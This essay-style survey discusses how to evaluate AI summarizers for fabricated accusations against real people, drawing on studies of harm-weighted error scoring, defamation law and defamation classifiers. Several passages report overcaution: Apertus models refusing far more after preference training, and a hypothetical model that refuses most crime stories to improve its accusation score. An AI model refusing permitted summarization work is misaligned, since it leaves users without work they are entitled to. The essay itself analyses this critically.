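A weight above 1 can therefore reverse the order only if the system with fewer errors makes more accusations. If A also made 0.05 accusations per 100 summaries, B would score better at every weight. If accusations made up the same share of both systems' errors, the weight would multiply both scores by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

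### Major and minor errors in clinical notes

Among studies that grade errors by severity, the closest to summarizing a supplied document is about medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran 18 experiments, mostly to compare ways of having GPT-4 turn transcripts of medical consultations into clinical notes. Each experiment covered 25 consultations, producing 450 notes and 12,999 sentences in total. Two doctors checked every sentence against the transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

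The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences and 1,712 omissions, so omissions were nine times as common. But 44% of the hallucinations were major, compared with 17% of the omissions. Among major errors alone, omissions were only 3.4 times as common (286 to 84). Giving major errors a higher weight narrows the gap, but omissions still have the higher total because they outnumbered hallucinations among both major and minor errors.

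Weights matter more when choosing between two of the best versions. Over 25 notes, one version made 1 major hallucination and 10 major omissions, while another made 2 major hallucinations and no major omissions. Counting only major errors, the second version is better unless a hallucination is more than ten times as bad as an omission. But a very high weight would let a single sentence decide the comparison, and the difference between one hallucination and two could easily be chance.

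Asgari and colleagues also graded the major errors using a table of injury severity and number of patients affected. Severe psychological trauma, for example, is "considerable" for one patient and "major" for several. A similar table for accusations could use the seriousness of the alleged wrong and the number of readers, so the same accusation could be graded as more serious in a search overview than in a private summary.

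A table like this ranks harms but doesn't show how many minor ones equal a severe one, so any weighted total depends on an assumption about that ratio. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which scores risky language in medical answers, has the same limitation because its hand-set weights express relative severity, not a calibrated estimate of harm.

### Equal error rates, different worst errors

In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang tested whether models that make the same number of errors also make equally serious ones. Twenty-one open-weight models answered 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law. AI judges graded each answer in half-point steps from 0 (correct) to 4 (major fabrication), and three people graded a sample of 519 answers.

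Wang summarizes each model with a formula from the study of earthquakes,

log₁₀ *N*(*m*) = *a* − *bm*,

where *N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*. (The *a* here is a constant, not a count of accusations.) A low *b* means that errors become rarer only slowly as severity rises. Of the 210 possible pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of *b*. With grades from AI judges alone, there were 31 such pairs.

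However, a low *b* doesn't necessarily mean more severe errors. The table shows Wang's main example (DeepSeek and Ministral) and a second pair on a subset of 4,000 questions that AI judges graded. "Severe" means a grade of 3 or more.

| Model | Answers with an error | Severe errors per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.7% | 4,261 |
| Ministral-14B | 58.6% | 4,260 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 38.7% | 62,742 |
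| Llama-4-Maverick | 55.3% | 3,012 |

Weighting errors by harm would probably reverse the comparison between DeepSeek and Ministral. DeepSeek looks more dangerous when judged by *b*, which is much lower than Ministral's (0.655 against 1.122). But the two models made severe errors at the same rate, and Ministral made more moderate errors, so a harm-weighted total would probably favour DeepSeek.

Gemma and Llama are a better example of how an error rate can hide severe errors. Gemma made fewer errors than Llama but about 20 times as many severe ones. By the formula for a tie, Gemma ranks ahead only if a severe error counts less than about 3.8 times as much as an ordinary one. This change in ranking may not be reliable, because the two error rates were almost equal on the full 10,000 questions (55.8% for Gemma and 55.4% for Llama). Gemma still made more than three times as many severe errors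 on that set.

AI judges also exaggerate severity. In a pilot with 100 answers, they caught every answer that a person graded 3 or higher, but a person agreed with only 22% of the grades of 3 or higher that the judges gave. Weighting errors by harm would magnify the effect of these mistakes. If a fabricated accusation had a weight of 21, a judge that mistook an accurate report of an arrest for one would penalize the system as much as for 21 wrong dates.

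Wang also tried to predict how many severe errors each model would make on hard questions from its errors on easy ones. The prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the true number for only four of the 21 models, and it was too low for most of the others. If the same is true of summaries, evaluators can't estimate the number of false accusations by extrapolating from the number of wrong dates. It may not be, because the models in this study answered from memory, without a source.

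### Weights that barely changed the ranking

Other studies weighted errors by harm and found that the ranking of systems or methods hardly changed. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) studied AI models that answer questions about medical images. Because a hospital might accept a model's most confident answers without review, the study compared methods of estimating confidence by how many answers each would let through while keeping the error rate below a limit.

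One analysis sorted question types into three levels of harm and tried three sets of weights (1, 1, 1; 1, 2, 4; and 1, 3, 9). The ranking of the methods stayed almost the same, but the amount of work they could accept changed. On the SLAKE benchmark, with a 20% error limit, the best method could accept 34.6% of the work under equal weights and 19.9% under the 1, 3, 9 weights. On GMAI-MMBench, the best methods' share rose slightly, from 10.9% to 12.4%.

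Results on the two benchmarks moved in opposite directions because the more harmful questions were harder for the models on one and easier on the other. On SLAKE, accuracy fell from 79.3% on the least harmful questions to 43.3% on the most harmful. On GMAI-MMBench, it rose from 38.1% to 50.4%. The shares of accepted work are all best cases, since the researchers could see the answers when they chose each cutoff. A language model drafted the harm levels, and no clinician validated them.

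For accusations, the equivalent question is whether models summarize crime stories less accurately than other news. Park and colleagues' study of retold news articles weakly suggests that they do, since at least one judge found distorted responsibility more often in summaries of the most violent news.

The scores in *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) don't support its claim that weights substantially changed its ranking of models. The paper tested eight models for demographic bias on 12 datasets and combined the results into one total. It gave medicine, law, hiring and mental health a weight of 3; education, recommendations and translation a weight of 2; and news summaries and general chatbots a weight of 1. It reports that GPT-4.1 fell from second place to fourth with these weights.

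The "unweighted" column in their results isn't the average of the scores beside it. For example, it gives Claude 4 a score of 76.3, although the model's 12 scores average 60.9. With the averages recalculated, GPT-4.1 ranks fifth with or without weights, and weighting changes the ranking only by swapping two pairs of neighbouring models.

*HALF* puts news summaries in the mildest group because readers can usually find the information elsewhere. That may be reasonable for the subtle biases it measures, but it would be a poor rule for accusations, because a weight that depends only on the task is the same for a summary with a wrong date as for one with an invented conviction.

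Small harm weights sometimes can't change the error rate much. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a system that answers questions about building rules. The paper gives life-safety questions a weight of 3, compliance questions 2 and general questions 1. The 150 questions had a total weight of 386, an average of 2.57 each. The weighted error rate could therefore be at most 3 / 2.57 = 1.17 times the unweighted rate, which would happen if every error were about life safety. The actual change was about 4%.

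Accusations are the opposite case, because they are a small share of all errors and the weight may have to be large. A ranking that stays the same at weights of 3 or 9 could still change at 50. With Systems A and B, an evaluator who tried only weights up to 9 would have concluded that weighting by harm made no difference.

The way evaluators choose weights can also make a ranking look stable. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a test of medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. The paper searched a range of possible weights for those that kept the ranking of models stable. This is sensible for a leaderboard, but because the weights were chosen for stability, the stable ranking can't show that the weights don't matter.

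### One weighted total

Evaluators can account for harm with one weighted total, a separate harm score, or a maximum tolerated rate. The total is the easiest to use because it always produces a winner, but when fabricated accusations are rare, the winner can depend on luck.

Suppose an evaluator checks 2,000 summaries from each system. System B makes one fabricated accusation per 2,000 summaries on average, but a particular sample may contain none or several. The table uses the expected number of ordinary errors, so System A always scores 2.

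| Accusations found in B's sample | Chance | B's score if *w* = 10 | B's score if *w* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.45 | 3.45 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.95 | 5.95 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 2.45 or more | 8.45 or more |

At a weight of 50, B is the worse system, but it would win 37% of the time because the sample, by chance, contained no accusation. At a weight of 10, B is the better system and would lose only 8% of the time. The higher weight reflects greater concern for the accused, but it also makes the result noisier.

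A larger sample would reduce this noise but couldn't determine the right weight. People who set it at 10 would still choose differently from people who set it at 50, and readers who see only a single published total won't notice that disagreement unless they look up the weight.

### A separate harm score

Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *HearsayBench*, keep harm out of the total. They tested 15 models on 400 requests for advice from people whose options are restricted, such as refugees without papers. An AI judge graded each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, and the researchers combined four of them:

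overall = (3 × comprehension + 3 × capability + tone + honesty) / 8

Comprehension is whether the model understood the person's situation, and capability is whether the person could act on the advice. The researchers report harm separately because fluency could otherwise make up for dangerous advice.

GPT-6.1-Sol scored higher overall than Kimi-K2.6 (4.39 versus 3.60), but their harm scores were almost the same (3.08 and 3.06, where higher is safer). A reader who saw only the overall scores might expect GPT-6.1-Sol's advice to be much safer.

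Adding harm to the total score wouldn't necessarily have changed which model ranked higher. Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.55 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 overall but 0.09 points behind on harm. Harm would have had to count about six times as much as the other four qualities together for Sonnet to rank higher. Most readers of a combined score would not have learned that Sonnet, the weaker model overall, was slightly safer.

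An average harm score can also hide differences. GPT-6.1-Sol's 3.08 is the average of 3.48 for physical harm and 2.68 for social harm, and six models did better on social harm. Social harm includes punishment by a person's family, employer or community, so it resembles the damage from a false accusation. But the score measures harm to the person who asked for advice, not to someone else the response mentions.

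The separate score for fabricated accusations could be an unweighted count. Someone choosing a system would still have to weigh that count against the ordinary errors, unless one system did better on both.

The count also shows how little evidence there is when accusations are rare. From "none in 2,000 summaries", a careful reader could work out by the 3/*n* rule that the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 667. B would get that result more than a third of the time and A would get it every time, so the count often couldn't separate them, though it wouldn't rank B above A.

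### A maximum tolerated rate

An evaluator could also reject any system that makes more than, for example, one fabricated accusation per 10,000 summaries. System B, which makes one per 2,000, would then be rejected however few dates it got wrong.

Someone has to choose the limit, but uncertainty about it often matters less than uncertainty about a weight. People who disagree about whether the limit should be 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 10,000 can still agree to reject B, because its rate exceeds both. Their disagreement affects only systems whose rates fall between the two limits.

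It is hard to prove that a system meets the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, an evaluator needs about 30,000 summaries with no fabricated accusations, or about 47,000 with one. A test of 2,000 summaries is too small to show that any system meets the limit, though two fabricated accusations among them would be strong evidence that the rate is too high.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues measured how often an error limit fails when evaluators skip this proof. They set a 20% limit on errors among accepted answers. When they chose a confidence cutoff that just met the limit on the labeled questions, errors on new questions exceeded it in 409 of 778 cases, compared with 1 of 210 when they chose the cutoff with a statistical safety margin.

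The safety margin limited how many answers could be certified. With 1,000 labeled questions from SLAKE, their best method could certify 37.6% of the pooled answers from five models at the 20% limit. At a 10% limit, it could certify none of the pooled answers, and at 5% it could not certify any answers from any single model. Those models answered many questions wrongly to begin with, so a good summarizer's error rate would start much further below such limits. But a limit for accusations would also have to be far stricter than 5%.

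*HearsayBench* applies a similar idea to individual responses. If the judge finds a critical failure in the quality being scored, the score for that quality can't exceed 2 out of 5. Applied to summaries, this rule would work much like scoring each summary by its lowest-scoring sentence. Accurate sentences couldn't compensate for a fabricated accusation, but an average over thousands of summaries could still hide it.

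### From medical errors to accusations

None of these studies counted fabricated accusations, so they provide no basis for choosing a weight for them or for concluding that any two real summarizers resemble Systems A and B. Wang's results make such pairs plausible, since models with nearly equal error rates differed in how often they made severe errors. The studies in which rankings barely changed are weak evidence against such pairs, because the weights were small and the harmful cases were common.

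It is also unclear whether annotators would agree on how harmful an accusation is. In Wang's study, three human raters and two AI judges graded how wrong an answer was. The humans' average grades were fairly reliable, at 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the AI judges' average grades reached only 0.55. It is probably harder to judge how much a false report of theft would hurt a particular auditor, whose livelihood depends on a reputation for honesty.

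Instead of choosing a weight, an evaluator could publish the weight at which two systems tie. For A and B that weight is 21, so a buyer would only have to decide whether a fabricated accusation is worse than 21 ordinary errors. Many people could answer that immediately, even if they couldn't say whether the right weight was 50 or 500.

Estimating the tie point also requires a large sample. If the evaluator found one accusation in 2,000 of B's summaries, the 95% range for the tie point would be about 5 to 800, even if the ordinary error rates were known exactly. With 100 accusations in 200,000 summaries, the range would narrow to between 17 and 26.

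## Whether accusations should be a class of their own

Evaluators who count fabricated accusations separately don't have to decide how heavily to weight their harm against that of other errors. But wrong medicine doses and invented bank failures also do damage, so evaluators have to justify giving accusations their own category. Most of the reasons for doing so concern who gets hurt and the distinctions the law already makes. The objections are mainly about how developers might respond to the score.

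### The person who can't complain

A user who misses a train because a summary got the time wrong will complain, so the company has a commercial reason to fix such errors. A false accusation may bring no complaint, because the user may not know it is false and the accused may not know it exists. User ratings don't help much either, since a user who believes the accusation has no reason to mark the answer down.

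Henderson and colleagues point out that defamation law covers only statements that reach someone other than the person they concern. If Paul Marsh searches for his own name and reads a false statement that he is a convicted thief, nobody has defamed him yet. He may have a claim if his landlord runs the same search, but he won't know about it.

Errors are also harder to correct in a chatbot's output than in a newspaper, because a chatbot often writes new text for each query and there may be no page to take down. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, Volokh proposes that once someone reports a false statement, companies use software to check new outputs against a table of reported falsehoods and block any matches. He expects the software to block some harmless mentions of a person and miss some rewordings, but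 thinks the law should require only reasonable steps. His proposal helps people who have found out about an accusation, while testing before release could also help people who never find out.

This argument applies to more than accusations, since a false report that someone has died or gone bankrupt also hurts a person who didn't ask for the summary. It supports a class for damaging errors about identifiable people, and accusations would be a large part of that class.

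### What the law singles out

American common law gives a better reason to single out accusations. Someone who sues over spoken words usually has to prove a financial loss, but not if the words falsely accuse them of a serious crime. Courts make the same exception for a few other statements, including some about a person's fitness for their profession. These exceptions fit a definition of accusation that includes serious wrongs as well as crimes.

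European data protection law gives a similar reason. Article 10 of the General Data Protection Regulation specifically restricts the handling of data about criminal convictions and offences, even when the data are correct. Article 5, the rule people usually cite, requires all personal data to be accurate, so it covers a wrong birthday as much as a false conviction. How either rule applies to text that a model writes anew for each user is less settled.

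Volokh's *Large Libel Models? Liability for AI Output* (2023) examines how American libel law might apply to chatbots. A private person suing over a matter of public concern generally has to show only that the company was negligent, so it matters whether the company considered the risk. In a later Volokh Conspiracy post, *More Negligence Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, he notes that OpenAI's 100-page report on GPT-4 never mentions libel, defamation or reputation, though it discusses self-harm, hateful content and instructions for finding illegal material. A separate entry for accusations in a safety report would at least show that the company had considered them.

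Testing for fabricated accusations carries a legal risk, because a company that knows its software keeps producing a particular falsehood and does nothing is easier to sue than one that never checked. Henderson and colleagues worry that companies could therefore try to escape liability by not examining what their models produce. They would remove this incentive by no longer basing liability on what a company knew. Instead, a company that followed standard practices for reducing false speech would have a safe harbour from liability. A test for fabricated accusations could become one of those practices.

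John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, reviewed Volokh's article for Jotwell and found most of it persuasive. But he thinks the prospects for liability are in some ways less grim than Volokh supposes, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*. He thinks much depends on which kinds of defamation occur with any frequency. Lawsuits are a poor guide to that, and the obvious way to find out is to count accusations separately.

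Counting fabricated accusations separately also raises fewer constitutional problems than a legal mandate would. Volokh's *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) considers AI output probably protected speech, though still subject to defamation law. The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) goes further and treats the choice of training data and guardrails as expression too. Under either view, an evaluator could still publish the count. *Law Proofing the Future* warns that rules written for one technology tend to become outdated and protect established companies, but a badly chosen benchmark category is much easier to change than a statute.

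### The Apertus release test

At least one developer already tests for defamation separately. Before releasing the Apertus 1.5 models, a Swiss team checked by hand whether the models would defame private people (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*).

The testers used a two-stage prompt about a lawsuit that never existed. They also looked for biographies accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about that person's life. They worked in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, and chose Serbian because it has relatively little training data.

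Results varied widely between languages and names. The models refused to write about the person in the vast majority of cases. When they did write, they added disclaimers, or the text couldn't reasonably be linked to anyone real. They rejected the imaginary lawsuit almost every time, except in Serbian.

The results and a recommendation from the team's safety lead went into a report that informed the decision whether to release the models. The team judged the models better than other common open models on this test and let the release go ahead. This relative standard would permit a fairly high rate of false accusations if competitors did worse, and Xu and colleagues don't give the counts needed to work out the rate.

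The test also used no source document, so it is weak evidence about summaries. Refusing to discuss a stranger from memory may be sensible, but a model that refuses to summarize a court report the user has supplied has failed at the task. An equivalent test for summaries would supply the report and check whether the model accused anyone who wasn't accused in it.

Xu and colleagues also match their tests to categories in two risk frameworks. MLCommons, an industry group that builds AI benchmarks, has a category for defamation. The matching category from NIST, the US standards agency, is "confabulation", which also includes harmless inventions. A developer who follows only the NIST framework could test for invented facts in general and never test for accusations.

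### Deciding what counts as an accusation

Critics of a separate class can fairly ask who decides what counts as an accusation. Annotators can usually agree on whether a date is wrong, but it is harder to say whether "Marsh has questions to answer" accuses him of anything.

German researchers have turned a similar judgment into a series of small ones. Zufall, Horsmann and Zesch (2019), in *From legal to technical concept*, broke the criminal law on insult and defamation into yes-or-no decisions about the text of a tweet. In the version that Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, gave to language models, there are six:

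1. Does the post target a living person or a distinguishable group? If not, stop.
2. Is it disparaging? If not, stop.
3. Is it mainly a value judgment rather than a factual claim? If not, stop.
4. Is it an abusive insult, meant only to defame? If so, it is criminally relevant.
5. Does it contribute to a debate of public interest? If so, it isn't.
6. Is it abusive criticism, mainly meant to offend? If so, it is criminally relevant.

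Zufall and colleagues found that laypeople could apply their scheme reliably enough compared with an expert, but were more lenient about what counts as disparaging.

The GermEval 2026 competition used labels from this scheme for its defamation task, on tweets from a right-wing extremist network. It scored systems by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision (*P*, the share of flagged posts that belong there) with recall (*R*, the share of posts in the class that the system finds):

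F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes, so defamatory tweets count as much as harmless ones even though they made up only 415 of the 3,263 training tweets. The winning system, described in *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (Steigerwald, Rudolph and Albrecht, 2026), used a vote among nine fine-tuned models and scored 83.02 out of 100 on 577 test tweets.

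Spelling out the steps helped the models in the experiments by Gnadt and colleagues. Four open models averaged a macro-F1 of 53.4 when the prompt only named the sections of the criminal code, and 59.2 when they answered the questions one at a time. GPT-5.5 went from 44.0 to 71.6, though it also received worked examples in the second case. An evaluator who wants software to find accusations should therefore give it a definition instead of relying on the model's interpretation of the word.

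However, a classifier with a good score can still give an unusable count. One of their prompted models found 74% of the defamatory tweets, but only 44.5% of its flags were right. A smaller fine-tuned model found 43.1%, and 70.2% of its flags were right. Their macro-F1 scores were almost equal (73.3 and 74.1), but for every 100 defamatory tweets, the first would flag about 166 tweets and the second about 61. Two evaluators who chose different models could therefore publish accusation rates that differ by a factor of nearly three.

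The German test also doesn't resolve factual accusations, the kind that matter most for summaries. "Dana Cole stole the money", the false sentence from the Harbour Fund example, is a factual claim, so the test stops at the third question. A court would need evidence from outside the tweet to decide whether the claim was true, and Gnadt and colleagues treat such undecided cases as not punishable. Their systems learned to find mostly insults. The tweets were also anonymised, so they can't show whether software confuses people with the same name.

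With a summary, the missing evidence is available, because the evaluator has the source. The later questions about insults and public debate can go, and three remain:

| Summary sentence | Does it identify someone? | Does it allege a serious wrong? | Does the source support the allegation? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police arrested Paul Marsh on suspicion of theft. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Supported accusation |
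| Police arrested Paul Marsh on a Tuesday on suspicion of theft. | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not the day | Ordinary error |
| Dana Cole stole the money. | Yes | Yes | No | Fabricated accusation |
| The fund's auditor was slow to report the loss. | Yes | Doubtful | No | Borderline |

The last row is still a difficult case. Gnadt and colleagues resolve doubtful cases in favour of the accused, who for them is the person who wrote the tweet. In a summary, the accused is the person it describes, so the same principle leads to the opposite result, and the auditor's case should count. I would be wary of including such cases in the main figure, though. It seems better to report them separately, so that readers who think slowness is no great wrong can ignore them.

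### True accusations that disappear

Henderson and colleagues raise a more serious worry. If a company can't predict what its model will say about people, the threat of lawsuits may lead it to build systems that say only positive things about them, or nothing. Such a system could hide accurate information about a sexual predator, or give students a cleaned-up version of history. A bad benchmark score gives companies the same incentive, though a weaker one than a lawsuit does.

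The loss would matter to users. In *The First Stab Theory*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers what may be the best argument for shielding AI companies from libel suits, which is that their output is a valuable first stab at research. Someone checking a financial adviser needs that first stab to include the adviser's real fraud conviction.

Apertus 1.5 shows that training can sharply increase refusals. On a set of difficult prompts that test for excessive refusal, the smaller model refused 7.6% before developers trained it on preferences between responses and 79.0% afterwards. The larger model's refusals rose from 24.7% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues caution that only the trend is meaningful, because some of the prompts deserve a refusal. The prompts also weren't requests to summarize crime stories. Still, a developer who trained a model heavily against false accusations could plausibly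 end up with one that avoids the subject. The models that retold news as stories already tended to make the perpetrator seem less to blame.

An evaluator can guard against this with a second number:

accusation retention = supported accusations that the summary keeps / accusations that a fair summary should include.

For the Harbour Fund story, the second quantity is one because the only item to count is the arrest of Paul Marsh. A model that writes "Authorities are looking into a matter at the Harbour Fund" fabricates nothing, but its retention is zero because it leaves out the arrest.

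Annotators would have to decide in advance which accusations belong in a fair summary, which takes time and some judgment. But they would need fairly few documents to check whether a model leaves those accusations out. With 500 crime stories that each contain one important accusation, and a true retention rate of 90%, the estimate would usually fall within about 2.6 percentage points of the true rate. This takes far less work than measuring the rate of fabricated accusations, which requires tens of thousands of summaries.

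### Summaries that excuse the wrong person

A summary of the Harbour Fund story that said "Police cleared Paul Marsh of the theft" would be false, but a count of accusations would not include it. If Marsh did take the money, the error would put the next charity to hire him at risk.

American courts have recognised that false praise can injure people. Henderson and colleagues cite a California case in which a student said a school administrator had sexually assaulted her. She sued the administrator's former employers, alleging that their falsely positive recommendations had led to the administrator's new job. The court held that this was enough for a claim of negligent misrepresentation.

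It makes sense to count false exonerations too, on a separate line. Subtracting them from the accusations would be a mistake, because a model that falsely accuses five people and falsely clears five others has made ten serious errors. Some sentences belong on both lines, such as "Police found that Dana Cole had invented the loss," which falsely accuses Cole and thereby falsely clears Marsh.

This objection shows that a count of accusations is incomplete, not that it is wrong. The objection would be stronger against a training method that penalized only false accusations, because the model could then lower its penalty by describing every suspect as innocent.

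### Refusals and the denominator

A model can also improve its score by declining to summarize risky documents. For example, two models might be asked to summarize the same 1,000 crime stories. Model C summarizes all of them and makes two false accusations. Model D refuses 600 and makes one false accusation in its summaries of the other 400.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| False accusations per 1,000 stories submitted | 2 | 1 |
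| False accusations per 1,000 summaries written | 2 | 2.5 |
| Stories refused | 0% | 60% |

Model D looks twice as safe on the first row and slightly worse on the second. Neither row is misleading when read with the third. People named in the stories are safer with Model D, but users get fewer than half the summaries they asked for, and the ones they do get are no more trustworthy.

The FACTS rule against evasive answers deals with part of this problem. An evaluator could also compare how often a model refuses crime stories with how often it refuses other news of the same length and difficulty. A model that refuses 60% of crime stories and 1% of business stories is avoiding the subject, but its overall refusal rate could still be low if crime stories were a small part of the test.

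### How many flags a reviewer has to read

A separate class is also useful after a model's release. Volokh suggests that a company recheck its model's output when software detects a likely allegation of misconduct. When he asked ChatGPT for law professors with criminal convictions, the answer included one who had supposedly faced plagiarism allegations. ChatGPT withdrew the claim when he asked for details, so an automatic second check might have caught it before he saw it.

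Checking only the summaries that accuse someone makes a large difference to the work. Suppose 1 summary in 10,000 contains a fabricated accusation. A detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the other summaries. If *π* is the share of checked summaries with a fabricated accusation, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

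*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

Suppose 100 of a million summaries contain a fabricated accusation. The detector catches 95 of them but also flags 9,999 others, so fewer than 1% of its flags are right. If only 2% of summaries accuse anyone and the detector checks only those 20,000, it still catches 95 but raises just 199 false alarms, so about 32% of its flags are right. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag would then need about 10 hours instead of 336.

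The 20,000 must include all the fabricated accusations, since a summary that fabricates an accusation accuses someone. The other assumptions are less certain. All the rates are invented, the first filter has to recognise every accusation, and the detector has to work as well on crime stories as on everything else. The table shows what happens when the last assumption fails.

| Summaries checked | False-alarm rate | Fabricated accusations caught | Total flags | Share of flags that are right |
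|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 1% | 95 | 10,094 | 0.9% |
| 20,000 that accuse someone | 1% | 95 | 294 | 32% |
| 20,000 that accuse someone | 10% | 95 | 2,085 | 4.6% |
| 20,000 that accuse someone | 13.3%, as for FaithJudge | 81 | 2,728 | 3.0% |

The last row, which uses FaithJudge's accuracy on difficult summaries, is probably pessimistic. Even there, the reviewer reads about 34 summaries for each fabricated accusation found, which is more manageable for a company than the 106 in the first row.

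The benefit shrinks when accusations are common. If a court-reporting service used the same detector at the original false-alarm rate, and 60% of its summaries accused someone, only about 1.6% of the flags would be correct. Its summaries would probably also contain more fabricated accusations, which would raise that share.

A filter does more harm by missing accusations than by passing on harmless summaries. If it missed 26% of accusations, as the better prompted model did with defamatory tweets, 26 of the 100 fabricated accusations would never reach the detector, which would catch about 70 instead of 95. A harmless summary that passes the filter only gets another automatic check, with a small chance of a needless flag. Developers should therefore set the filter to pass on doubtful cases, and the examples in its prompt can help. When Gnadt and colleagues gave their models as many defamatory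 examples as harmless ones, instead of mostly harmless ones, all four models detected more of the defamatory tweets. EuroLLM detected 85% of them, up from 43%, but only 19% of its flags were correct, down from 45%.
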